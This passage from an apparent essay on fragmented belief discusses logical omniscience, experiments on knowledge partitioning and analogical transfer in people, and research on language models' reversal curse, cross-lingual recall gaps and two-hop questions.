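Jack fails to retrieve one fact, but people who get a proof or a calculation wrong often have every fact they need in mind. Their mistakes are harder to explain with fragments. In a possible-worlds model, a truth of logic or mathematics is true in every world, so anyone who believes one such truth believes them all.

The first part of Stalnaker's solution was to propose that someone who seems not to know a mathematical truth is really ignorant of a fact about language, that a certain string of symbols expresses a truth. This fact is contingent, since the symbols could have meant something else. But a student may know that each axiom of a system expresses a truth, and that its rules of inference lead only from truths to truths. It follows that every theorem expresses a truth, yet no student knows this about every theorem. Stalnaker therefore added fragmentation,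 so that the student could have some of this information in one belief state and some in another.

Both parts have met with objections. Schwarz imagines a Martian who has no language but is very good at chess. The Martian seems to find something out when he thinks about his next move, but it can't be a fact about symbols. Hartry Field pointed out that someone untrained in mathematics might believe that a 60-degree angle can be trisected with compass and straightedge, or that a certain map needs more than four colours. Neither belief can be true, so in the model neither is true in any world. But someone with the first belief will reach for a compass, and someone with the second for coloured pencils. Field doubted that their attitudes to sentences could explain this difference.

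Schwarz's objection to fragments also uses chess. He knows the rules and can see where the pieces are, and together these facts entail that one move is better than another. But he is a bad player and chooses the worse move. If fragmentation explains the mistake, the fragment he used must have lacked either the rules or the position, but he took both into account. A reader replied that good players look further ahead than bad ones. This is true, but a fragment is closed under entailment, so a player with the rules and the position in one fragment already believes everything they entail, up to the end of the game.

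Bjerring and Tang (2023) turn this into a general argument in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*. They accept for the sake of argument that minds are fragmented and that logical knowledge is knowledge about sentences. If a person knows, within one fragment, that a few premises are true and also knows a few rules of inference, then they know every conclusion the rules can reach from those premises, because closure holds within a fragment. Even two premises and the rules for "not" and "if" can lead to extremely complicated conclusions.

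A defender of Stalnaker could divide the mind so finely that no fragment ever contained both the premises and the rules. But people can normally make easy inferences, such as working out that Rome has many fountains from knowing that Rome is hot and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains. If the fragments were that small, nothing would guarantee that people could do this. Bjerring and Tang also consider a person who knows a rule in general but fails to recognise a particular case of it. They reply that people usually miss such cases because they haven't grasped the form of the sentences, whereas the person in their argument understands the sentences fully.

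Bjerring and Tang direct the same argument at Elga and Rayo, who had rejected a single credence function because one that respects each obvious step in a chain must also respect the long step from beginning to end. Each row of an access table also contains a single credence function, so the same problem could arise within a row. Elga and Rayo can answer that nobody attends to all the sentences in a long proof at once. This works if people know only how "and" behaves in the sentences in front of them, but first-year logic students learn the rules in general form, for all sentences. Bjerring and Tang argue that a row with such a rule will cover sentences the student has never thought about, and that it would be arbitrary to deny students this knowledge just to save the theory. They also doubt that attention can provide the limit. If someone is attending to "S", "W" and the rule for "and", it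 is hard to see why a slightly longer sentence built only from these should be out of reach. Elga and Rayo do say that their account of what is obvious is a toy model and that the details for real people will be messy. But a more realistic limit would have to come from the effort of reasoning, which the table does not measure.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* focuses on that effort. It discusses an imaginary machine of Stalnaker's with two components, each of which registers whether one of two numbers is odd or even. Together, their results determine whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine can't act on this until someone adds a third component that combines them. Stalnaker saw the machine as support for fragmentation. The article uses it to argue that access can depend on how a system processes its information, even if that information isn't divided into separate belief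 states. A system could recognise that one formula entails a second, and that the second entails a third, but be unable to recognise that the first entails the third. A chess player could likewise hold the rules and the position in the same belief state and still miss the better move.

In a later post, *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz returns to chess and describes making a move that allows his opponent to checkmate him in two. A friend could explain the threat step by step without telling him anything he didn't know. He concludes that he had the information but failed to access it. He finds fragmentation more promising than impossible worlds because it treats such mistakes as failures of access, but he thinks it is too crude. A player can often combine two or three facts and act on the result, yet fail to combine seven or eight, and Schwarz knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for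 this. Information may also be stored in a form that is hard to convert into the one the task requires. A better model would have to account for how people retrieve and convert what they know, but not depend on the details of any particular brain. Schwarz isn't sure that such a model exists.

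## Experiments on people who do not use what they have learned

A bushfire spreads faster with the wind behind it, and faster uphill than down. When the wind blows down a slope, these effects work against each other. The fire may climb against a light wind, but a strong wind will drive it downhill. Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), in *Knowledge partitioning*, asked expert firefighters to predict how fires would spread. The experts were usually accurate, but made large errors when wind and slope were opposed. Lewandowsky, Dunn and colleagues (1997), in *Expertise in the management of bushfires*, had already mentioned research in which experts sometimes gave too little weight to terrain.

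In a second experiment, Lewandowsky and Kirsner described the same fires either as "to-be-controlled" fires, which a crew is trying to stop, or as back-burns, which a crew lights in the path of an advancing fire to starve it of fuel. The description should have made no difference, because a fire burns the same way whoever lit it. Yet the experts expected a fire to climb the slope against the wind when it was described as a back-burn, and to run downhill with the wind when it was described as to-be-controlled, so only one of their two predictions was right. Novices did not change their predictions in this way.

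The experts' mistake came from experience. Crews light back-burns only when the wind is light, so the slope matters most. Most of the fires they have to control burn in strong winds, which usually outweigh the slope. Firefighters are therefore usually right to expect the slope to matter most in a back-burn and the wind to matter most in a fire they have to control. These expectations fail only when the weather is unusual for the kind of fire described.

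Lewandowsky and Kirsner suggest that expertise may consist of separate components, some of which contradict each other. If so, a firefighter stores one body of knowledge about back-burns and another about fires to be controlled. But the firefighter might instead have a single store of knowledge about fire and retrieve only part of it on hearing "back-burn". Or the firefighter might have all of it in mind, including the effect of slopes, and fail to notice how much the slope matters for this fire. The predictions alone do not show which of the three explanations is right.

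The researchers had given the experts the physical conditions for each fire, so the experts learned nothing more about the wind from the word "back-burn". Otherwise, a defender of the unified model could try to explain these results without any division. Crews light back-burns only in light winds, so someone with a single consistent map would take the word as evidence that the wind is light.

The firefighters answered the same question both times, namely where the fire would go, so their case raises the same difficulty as D.F.'s for models in which belief is relative to a question. An access table would need only two rows, one for back-burns and one for fires to be controlled.

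### Learning a curve in two halves

Firefighters learn about fires in many ways over many years, so it is hard to say what any one of them has stored. Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang (2002) therefore taught a simplified version of the task to non-experts. The participants had to learn how the speed of a fire on a slope depends on the strength of a downhill wind, a relationship that is U-shaped on a graph. As the wind picks up, it slows the fire's climb until wind and slope are in balance. Beyond that point, the fire runs downhill and speeds up as the wind gets stronger.

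In each training trial, participants saw a value for the wind and a label. Most fires on the falling half of the curve had the label "back-burn", and most on the rising half had the label "to-be-controlled". The label did not affect the correct answer, so participants could have ignored it and learned the whole curve.

When the researchers later paired strong winds with the label "back-burn", many participants extended the falling half of the curve as if it had never turned upwards. The researchers also trained two comparison groups, each on only one half of the curve. Participants who had learned both halves under different labels answered much like those who had learned only the half that went with the label they were shown.

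*Population of Linear Experts* (2004), by Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke, turned this into a general model of how people learn such relationships. An "expert" in this model is a rule that can be drawn as a straight line on a graph. A learner has many such rules, and the context helps to determine which one produces the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one rule gives the speed of the fire as 15 minus the wind, and another gives it as the wind minus 5. Both give a speed of 5 when the wind is 10. When the wind is 13, the first gives 2 and the second gives 8, so a learner who uses the first for back-burns and the second for fires to be controlled will give different answers for the same wind, depending on the label. Neither rule is accurate over the whole curve, but each works fairly well on its own half, and two straight lines are easier to learn than a curve.

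In a 2004 study, Yang and Lewandowsky found the same pattern when people sorted objects into categories. Participants saw rectangles of varying height, each with a vertical bar somewhere inside, and learned to sort them into groups A and B. The correct rule had two boundaries, with A between them and B on either side. Rectangles near one boundary appeared in one colour and rectangles near the other boundary in another. Half the rectangles of each colour belonged to each group, so colour didn't reveal a rectangle's group, but it did indicate which boundary was useful. At the end, people used the boundary associated with a rectangle's colour even when the rectangle was far beyond the other boundary. They put the same rectangle in A when it was one colour and in B when it was the other.

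These results come closest to showing that people keep knowledge in separate stores. In *Context gated knowledge partitioning in categorization* (2003), Yang and Lewandowsky report that some participants were unaffected in one context by knowledge they clearly showed in another, and conclude that partitioning can be complete. But a person who kept both boundaries in one store, and looked up only the one that matched the colour, would sort the rectangles in the same way. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need evidence besides people's answers, such as how quickly they can combine the two boundaries once told that both always apply.

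Not everyone divides a task like this. In *Knowledge partitioning in forecasting*, Yang and Lee had people predict the position of a target that moved in a regular wave. A cue changed in step with the movement for some participants and at random for others. Both groups learned the task well, but only some of the people whose cue matched the movement came to rely on it.

Proulx, Hélie and colleagues (2007), in *Using knowledge partitioning to investigate the psychological plausibility of mixtures of experts*, tested the 2004 model with variations on the firefighting task. When they added irrelevant information to the display, fewer participants partitioned the curve. With more training sessions, partitioning into straight lines seemed to disappear. Some people still divided the curve into pieces that were not straight, which the researchers attributed to difficulty judging where its lowest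 point was. They accept that people may learn by combining several rules, but think the 2004 model overestimates how common partitioning is and how simple the rules are. In other sorting experiments, partitioning was absent only when people learned the task quickly and became very good at it.

If practice removes partitioning in the laboratory, it is puzzling that expert firefighters showed it and novices did not. Differences between what laboratory participants and firefighters practised may explain this. Laboratory participants found out immediately whether they were right, and their answers improved only if they learned the whole relationship. A firefighter rarely sees a back-burn in a strong wind, so the rule for back-burns seldom fails. Kalish, Lewandowsky and Davies argue in *Error-driven knowledge restructuring in categorization* that people reorganise what they know only when they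 are dissatisfied with it and have a usable alternative. A firefighter whose predictions usually come true has no reason to be dissatisfied. Training can supply both conditions, and Lewandowsky and colleagues found that visual aids helped people form a more integrated picture of how fires behave.

### The general and the tumour

The firefighting experiments required people to use one body of knowledge on problems that looked alike. In another line of research, people had to apply a solution they had just read to a problem that looked completely different. In this problem, devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker, a patient has a stomach tumour that doctors cannot operate on. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, while a weaker ray would harm neither. Duncker asked how doctors could use the rays to destroy only the tumour.

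One good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. Gick and Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) uses a story with a matching solution. A general wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off. The general splits his army into small groups and sends each down a different road, so that they all reach the fortress together.

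Of 50 students who had not read any story, 8 per cent thought of the converging rays. Another group first read the story about the general, learned from the instructions that it might give them some hints, and could look back at it whenever they liked. In this group 76 per cent found the solution, although some left out part of it, such as the need for the rays to arrive at the same time.

To find out whether people would make the connection from memory, Gick and Holyoak ran a smaller experiment with 27 participants. Each memorised three stories and wrote each out from memory. The story of the general came second, between two that had nothing to do with the tumour. After a few minutes' break, they all tried Duncker's problem. Twelve were told in their instructions that one of the stories might give them a hint, and eleven of them found the full solution. It was much less common among the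 other fifteen. In Pedone's (2001) summary of this and related experiments, about 10 per cent of people solved the problem with no story, about 30 per cent solved it after reading the story without a hint, and roughly another 50 per cent solved it once they had the hint.

Of every ten people who read the story, about three found the solution without help, and one of those three would probably have found it without reading the story. About five more found it only after someone told them to use the story, and the remaining two failed even then.

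The five people who needed the hint show the difference between having information and having access to it. The hint contained nothing about rays, armies or different directions, and in the memory experiment it didn't even specify which of the three stories to use. They must have learned whatever they knew about converging forces before they saw the hint. They also remembered the story, because they had written it out a few minutes earlier.

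Unlike a reminder to Egan's friend that computers need electricity, the hint gave participants new information, because it told them that one of the stories was relevant. A defender of the unified model could therefore argue that the hint changed what people believed, and that the new belief led them to the solution. But this doesn't explain why they needed the hint. If everything they believed had been available to them all along, they could have compared the general's problem with the doctor's without being told to.

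The story gave people the solution to a military problem, and to solve Duncker's problem they also had to work out what corresponded to the army, the roads and the mines. This takes effort, and people can fail at it even when they are trying to use the story. In an earlier think-aloud experiment, one participant had suggested using many weak rays but saw that a weak ray alone would do nothing to the tumour. When the experimenter suggested going back to the story, the participant said they had already been trying to apply it. They then remembered that the general had divided his army, and suggested using rays from several directions.

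Another participant in that experiment had read a different version, in which the general learns that one road is open and sends his army down it. The corresponding solution is to send the rays down the patient's throat. This participant noticed only that the general had received extra information and that the doctor might need some too, a similarity too vague to help.

Even with the hint, people did better when the two problems matched more closely. Gick and Holyoak wrote another story in which the same general splits up his army and sends it down the same roads, but to put on a parade that the whole country can see. The paragraph describing the solution was almost word for word the same as in the attack story. Of the people who read the parade story, 49 per cent found the converging rays solution, compared with 76 per cent of those who read about the attack.

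People also had difficulty using their own ideas. Gick and Holyoak gave 45 students the general's problem without its solution, then asked them to use their answers to help solve the tumour problem. Twenty-two suggested sending small groups down different roads, but only nine of these went on to suggest rays from different directions, even though all 22 had the right idea on a page in front of them. Gick and Holyoak note that students had suggested about three answers each to the general's problem, so they may have overlooked the useful one.

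People without a hint may never have thought of the story, or may have thought of it without seeing that it was relevant. Pedone names both as major obstacles. One result suggests that seeing the relevance was often the harder part. In their last experiment, Gick and Holyoak had people try Duncker's problem, read the story, and then try the problem again. The doctor's difficulty should still have been fresh in their minds when they read about the general's, but people without a hint still found the solution much less often than those given one. This result is hard to explain as a failure to remember the story.

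Separate stores could play some part too, if people file a military story under one heading and a medical problem under another, as Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory might lead us to expect. But the stories were only a few minutes old, and a hint was enough for people to connect them to the problem. A simpler explanation is that people look for help in things that resemble the problem on the surface. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) point out that beginners in statistics or computer programming often use one worked example as a guide to another, but do so much less often without prompting when the two come from different subjects and look different. In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) proposed that people notice analogies through semantic cues, and that drawing a general principle from the particular stories would help them do so. The principle that many weak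 forces can meet at one point is not specific to armies, so a problem about rays might bring it to mind more easily than the story.

Using the story also had disadvantages. Students who had read about the attack proposed fewer other ideas for treating the tumour, on average 1.2 compared with 2.1 for those who had read nothing. In the experiment where students found their own solutions, many had suggested that the general send his small groups one after another down a single road. These students were more likely than the others to suggest spreading the rays out over time, which would not work because the healthy tissue would receive as much radiation as the tumour. People can draw the wrong lesson from a story, so connecting every new problem with everything they have read would not always help them.

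### Missing an error in plain sight

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two". They know that Noah took the animals, and would say so at once if asked whose ark it was. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

Separate stores are an unlikely explanation, because Noah's name and the pairs of animals belong to the same story, and people must have retrieved that story to answer "two". They seem to have missed that the name in the question needed checking. Moses is also an Old Testament figure, so his name fits well enough for people to overlook the error, and the question directs their attention to the number of animals.

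Some people who answer "two" may notice the wrong name, assume that the speaker meant Noah and answer the question they think was intended. This would be like Norby's example of the man with the gold tooth, where a listener goes along with a mistake to keep the conversation moving. Asking afterwards whether anything was wrong with the question would help to distinguish these people from those who missed the error. Someone who had silently corrected the name could say so, but someone under the illusion would be surprised.

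This kind of lapse is more like the power cut than the tumour problem. The person has the relevant fact, needs no reasoning to apply it and would recognise the mistake as soon as someone pointed it out. The tumour problem requires people to work out a new solution or recall a story from a different subject.

### Keeping thoughts apart to avoid distress

Psychologists also use the word "compartmentalization" for a defence mechanism, in which a person keeps thoughts or feelings apart because bringing them together would be painful. Someone who prides himself on his honesty might regularly inflate his expense claims and never think about his honesty while filling in the forms. From the outside, he looks like a person with fragmented beliefs, who relies on one picture of himself when he talks to his children about lying and on another when he claims expenses.

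The people in the experiments had no such motive. The students who failed to connect the fortress story with the tumour problem were trying to solve the problem and had nothing to gain by missing the connection. The firefighters' two expectations depended on the conditions in which they had met each kind of fire, not on a conflict they wanted to avoid. People who overlook the name Moses in a question about the ark are not protecting themselves either.

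The difference should also show in how people respond to a reminder. Most of the participants who were told that a story might help used it well. If the man with the expense claims is defending himself, he is more likely to respond to a remark about his honesty with irritation, an excuse or a change of subject. He might say that everyone does it or that the company underpays him, which would let him continue the habit without changing his opinion of himself.

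The two can be hard to tell apart when a person has both a motive for keeping thoughts separate and an ordinary reason for not connecting them. The man may fill in his forms in a hurry at the end of the month, when nothing reminds him of honesty. If he corrected the claims as soon as his wife mentioned them, that would suggest he had not made the connection. Self-protection would be the better explanation if he had to be reminded every month and resented it.

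## Facts a model gives in one direction or one language only

Researchers can control what a language model learns by inventing a fact and fine-tuning the model on sentences they choose to state it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues did this with fictional celebrities in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). Models that had learned a fact from sentences of the form "A is B" could often give B when asked about A, but could not give A when asked about B. The researchers called this failure the reversal curse.

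### Invented celebrities and real parents

One invented fact was that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description in 30 of the facts and after it in 30 others. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a model from 2020, on 30 wordings of each fact and then tested it with wordings it had not seen. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers from the largest version of GPT-3.

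| Order in the training sentences | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50 per cent is low partly because matching a whole description word for word is harder than matching a name. The failures in the last column were complete. A model could have ranked the right name just behind a wrong one, but the researchers found no difference between the probability it gave to the right name and the probability it gave to a random name from the list. Results were no better with smaller versions of GPT-3, a Llama model, more facts in more wordings, or an extra set of facts stated in both orders, from which a model might have learned that such facts are reversible.

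GPT-3 could reverse a statement that was in its prompt. In that version of the test, the three larger sizes of the model were always right and the smallest was right at least 96 per cent of the time. The model had difficulty only when it had to get the fact from its weights.

Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It answered 79 per cent of these questions correctly, which gave the researchers 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they named the parent and asked for the child, GPT-4 succeeded for only 33 per cent of the pairs, even though it needed just one correct answer in ten attempts. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. Every pair came from GPT-4's correct answers, so each failure concerned a fact it had already given in the other direction.

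This second test is weaker evidence about training, because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. Its developers may also have trained it to avoid giving out information about private individuals. But the Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

A fair test has to reverse the relation as well as the words. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, a dog is a mammal, but a model would be wrong to conclude that a mammal is a dog. The tests with celebrities avoid this problem because each description was meant to fit only one person, and if A is B's mother, then B is A's child.

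### Why the path runs one way

In the sentence about Daphne Barrington, her name comes before the title of her work, so next-word training adjusts the model's weights to make the title more likely after the name. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this changes the model's representation of the name to include information about the title.

The name came before the title in the training sentence, so learning to predict the name did not teach the model to produce it from the title. Each time the model trains on the sentence, the link from name to title gets stronger, but a link from title to name need not form. Berglund and colleagues offer this only as a sketch of an explanation.

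A model that gives "A is B" but not "B is A" has not contradicted itself, because it has learned to predict texts and the two sentences are different texts. But people who write that A is B often write elsewhere that B is A, so a good predictor trained on the first sentence should assign a higher probability to the second, which the models did not do.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared ordinary next-word training with two methods that hide some words and have the model predict them from the words on both sides. Ordinary training left accuracy on reversed questions near zero, even though the training texts gave many other facts in both directions. On the fictional celebrities, one of the hiding methods reached 45 per cent with a version of Google's Gemma 3, and the other reached 86.4 per cent with BERT, an older model built to fill in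 blanks.

The researchers then repeated the training without ever hiding the name, so the model never had to predict it from the description. Accuracy fell to zero with both methods. This supports the explanation sketched by Berglund and colleagues, since the model produced the name from the description only when training had required it to.

### What a name brings to mind

The order of a sentence can also affect questions that run forwards. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's date and place of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work in six sentences. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about one half of the people, and asked the same questions about the other half.

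A model trained on one biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order, could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 per cent of new questions correctly. With five biographies per person, in varied wording and with the sentences shuffled, it answered 96.6 per cent correctly.

To help explain the difference, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a probe to guess a person's employer from the model's internal activity at several points in the biography. In the model with one biography per person, the probe was right about 2 per cent of the time until just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. The model had learned to associate the employer with the combination of birth date, university and subject that came before it, so a question that gave only the person's name did not contain enough information for the model to retrieve the employer.

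In the model that had read five shuffled biographies, the probe was nearly always right as soon as the person's name had appeared. When the order varies between biographies, the name still reliably predicts the employer, but the preceding sentence does not. Dates of birth fit this explanation too, since they always came straight after the name in the single biographies, and the model could answer 33 per cent of the questions about them.

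An access table for the first model would need one row for prompts that repeat the biography up to the missing fact and another for prompts that give only a name. Like Jang and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model can benefit from variety in other facts. When they varied the biographies of some people, the model answered more questions about people with only one biography.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2*, found that varying the wording of training texts did not make facts reversible. They asked models to name the person with a given date of birth and other details, and accuracy was close to zero unless the training texts put those details before the name. The models also showed smaller failures of the same kind. A model might give someone's full date of birth but struggle to give only the year. If its training texts always mentioned the employer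 before the place of work, it could answer "Which company and where?" more easily than "Where and which company?"

### What persists in newer models

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now old models, and their successors may have seen many facts in both orders because of much larger training sets. Calderon and colleagues asked four questions about each Wikipedia fact, two of which reversed the direction of the original text, so their results show how much of the problem remains. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the original direction and 74 per cent when the question reversed it. Twelve of the thirteen models did worse on reversed questions. Changing the wording without changing the direction made no measurable difference.

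Written reasoning raised GPT-5's score by 12 percentage points on questions in the original direction and by 19 on reversed ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. The reversal curse is therefore a moderate handicap for GPT-5 on facts from Wikipedia, and reasoning removes most of it. Nobody controlled GPT-5's training data, so these results don't show whether newer models can reverse a fact that appeared in training in only one order.

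Calderon and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice versions of the questions, and there the reversed questions were no harder. They conclude that the models have the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. But the test shows only that the fact is stored, not that it is stored in both directions, because the options put the answer in the prompt. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is one of the options, a model that can only recall the Boardwalk when given Oasis can still see that the option fits.

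A model can use the same method when a question lists no options. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on fictional celebrities and then trained it to reason about what it had learned. They asked it to name a free-diver who had swum with the mythical Kraken. In its written reasoning, the model went through more than fifteen people. It recalled that Cassidy Hammond was an architect and Tessa Montgomery a hoverboard racer, rejected both, and kept going until it found the right person.

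This is like finding the name for a number by reading through an ordinary phone book. Each step goes from a name to a description, the direction the model had learned. The method works only if the right name comes up and the model then recalls its description correctly, and neither is certain. To make the names available, the researchers had trained the model to produce random names from a list of 120. The model failed without reasoning, even when it had sixteen attempts. Reasoning clearly improved its results, but it still did much worse than when all the facts were in its prompt. Reasoning helped more with questions that the model could also answer indirectly, through other facts.

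### What training can repair

Some remedies change the training texts so that the model has to predict in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once in the normal order and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. These models did far better on reversed questions. On standard tests, they also did better than ordinary models trained on the same texts.

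Other methods change what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported a fine-tuning method that raised a Llama model's accuracy on one reversal test by about 70 percentage points. The results of such methods can depend heavily on the material. In the study by Coda-Forno and colleagues, the hiding method reached 45 per cent on celebrities but only 16.7 per cent on comparisons between nonsense words.

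Coda-Forno and colleagues also found no sign that a repaired model stores a fact once and can retrieve it in either direction. The internal activity for a fact was far from the activity for its reverse. In the repaired Gemma model, a probe could not distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. The probe could detect only linear relations, so a more complicated link is still possible. But the results suggest that training had added a separate reversed version of each fact, and had not taught the model to use one stored fact in both directions.

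Lampinen and colleagues' remedy, adding written-out inferences to the training texts, has a similar limit. When Chaudhry and colleagues added them for one set of facts, the model answered better about those facts but not about a second set without them. The habit of reasoning, by contrast, carried over to the second set.

### Forward and backward recall in people

People also find some things easier to recall in one direction. Most of us can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and psychologists have found that lists are harder to repeat in reverse. In a 1995 study that Berglund and colleagues cite, Li and Lewandowsky found that changing how the material looked on the screen affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that people do the two tasks differently.

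Calderon and colleagues compare their results with having a name on the tip of one's tongue, though they don't claim that the underlying processes are the same. A person in this state is sure they know the name, would recognise it at once, and can sometimes recall it by thinking about related things. Similarly, the models chose correct answers that they could not produce, and reasoning helped them produce more.

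The comparison with people does not hold for the fine-tuned models. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can normally say who the first woman in space was, and Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in people as stark as the one they found. Jack's trouble with the person in 23-H is notable because people can usually answer such questions. GPT-3 failed on practically all of them, and the right name was no more likely than a random one. GPT-5's smaller gap looks more human, but this may be because it has read many facts in both orders, whereas a person often needs to hear a fact only once.

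### One fact in several languages

The language of a question can also affect whether a model gives a fact. *ECLeKTic* (2025) tests this with questions about facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of twelve languages. Each fact was checked to be of particular interest to speakers of the article's language. A model whose training data probably included a fact in Japanese, for example, has to answer a question about it in the other eleven languages.

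In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) gave this test and two others to twenty models, the newest from 2026. On the questions that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B answered correctly in the original language, it scored 61 per cent in the other languages. The equivalent score for the smaller GPT-OSS 20B was 53.5 per cent. Changing the language therefore seems to make a model miss about four in ten of the facts it had given correctly, with the larger model missing fewer.

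Bajpai and colleagues argue that these figures are misleading because a model's answers vary even within one language. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five out of ten attempts in Japanese. If language made no difference, it should also be right in about five out of ten attempts in German, but comparing one correct Japanese answer with one wrong German answer would suggest that the model couldn't retrieve the fact in German. The researchers therefore asked each question ten times in each language and compared the success rates. By this measure, both GPT-OSS models kept about 82 per cent of their original success rate in other languages, so the larger model knew more but was no better at transferring that knowledge between languages.

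They also found that the gap between languages has narrowed over time. It has almost closed on the other two tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge and reasoning, but models still have more difficulty with facts that appear in only one language.

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, trace much of the gap between languages to answers that vary more in languages other than the original. When they combined several answers to reduce this variation, transfer between languages improved by up to 12 percentage points. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports that models very rarely answer a hard question correctly in every language, and that their answers vary more in languages with less training text. An access table for such a model should therefore list how often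 the model gives the fact in each language, since a yes or no would hide most of the pattern.

### Retrieving the fact or putting it into words

A model that gives a fact in English but not in Korean may fail to retrieve it when asked in Korean, or may retrieve it but fail to express it. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found both failures. The models it examined retrieved facts through a mechanism that worked mainly in English, then translated the answer into the language of the question. Sometimes the internal English answer was already wrong, and sometimes the model mistranslated a correct one.

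*Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) identifies the move into the target language as the main point of failure. For example, Llama 2, a 2023 model, failed at this step when asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada. Some failures of expression are visible in the output, as in *PolyFact* (2026), where a model asked a question in a language written in Latin script often gave the right answer in English. Further training reduced this problem overall but seems to have made it worse for questions about proper names.

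Experiments with written reasoning suggest that retrieval also matters. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, tested models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast in 17 languages. They told the models to reason in one language or another and then answer in the language of the question. The table shows how many percentage points each method added over answering directly.

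| Language of the reasoning | Facts found in every language's Wikipedia | Facts found in only one |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the question | 7 | 6 |
| English | 12 | 9 |
| Chosen by the model after considering where the fact comes from | 16 | 15 |

The gain from English could come from either source. A model that fails to turn an internal English answer into Korean might succeed once it has written the answer in English and can translate it. But if expression were the only problem, no other language should do better than English. The further gain in the last row suggests that some facts are easier to retrieve in the language the model learned them in.

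Thinking about where a fact comes from may also have helped the models recall it. When Diskind and colleagues told the models to reason in the language of the original article, accuracy on the facts found in one language was 51.0 per cent, slightly below the 53.1 per cent the models reached when they chose the language themselves. The facts in the first column of results were available in the language of the question, so the models may well have read them in that language, but they still recalled more of them by reasoning in another.

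### Pierre and the two names of London

In 1979, the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined a Frenchman named Pierre who speaks only French and has heard wonderful things about Londres. Pierre sincerely says "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours and sincerely says "London is not pretty". He never realises that Londres and London are the same city, and he keeps both opinions. Kripke asked whether Pierre believes that London is pretty.

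Lewis replied in 1981 that Pierre can truly be described both as believing that London is pretty and as believing that London is not pretty. Yet Lewis held that Pierre believes neither of the propositions expressed by "London is pretty" and "London is not pretty." In a possible-worlds model, the worlds Pierre has not ruled out each contain two cities, a pretty one he has heard of and an ugly one he lives in. London is the pretty city in some of these worlds and the ugly one in others, so neither proposition is true in all of them. Pierre's beliefs are therefore consistent.

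An obvious objection to Lewis's view is that believing that London is pretty is just believing the proposition that London is pretty. In *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, McGlone thinks that Lewis answered this objection, but that a slightly different version gives good reason to doubt his view. According to McGlone, neither Lewis nor others who hold such a view, including Stalnaker, have dealt with this second version convincingly.

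If Lewis is right, Pierre's case differs from Lewis's own in Princeton. Lewis had two conflicting pictures of the town and corrected them as soon as he put them together. Pierre could think about Londres and London at the same moment without noticing anything wrong, because he doesn't know that the two names refer to one city. A unified model can describe him with a single map that shows two cities. He would also learn something if a neighbour told him that Londres is London.

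Some language models fail as Pierre does. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that a model hardly ever recalls a fact consistently across languages if it fails to match those languages' names for the same thing. Prompts that helped the model match the names also made its answers more consistent. One way to tell the two kinds of failure apart is to ask the model to translate the name. If it can't, it may have the same problem as Pierre. If it translates "Londres" as "London" but still gives a fact about the city only in French, it has the information that Pierre lacked, and its failure is closer to Jack's.

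## Two facts a model holds but does not combine

A language model may complete "The performer of Imagine is" with "John Lennon" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with "Yoko Ono", yet fail to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) gives this example. Researchers call the last prompt a two-hop question because it takes two lookups, one from the song to Lennon and one from Lennon to Ono. The question doesn't name Lennon, who is the bridge between the two facts.

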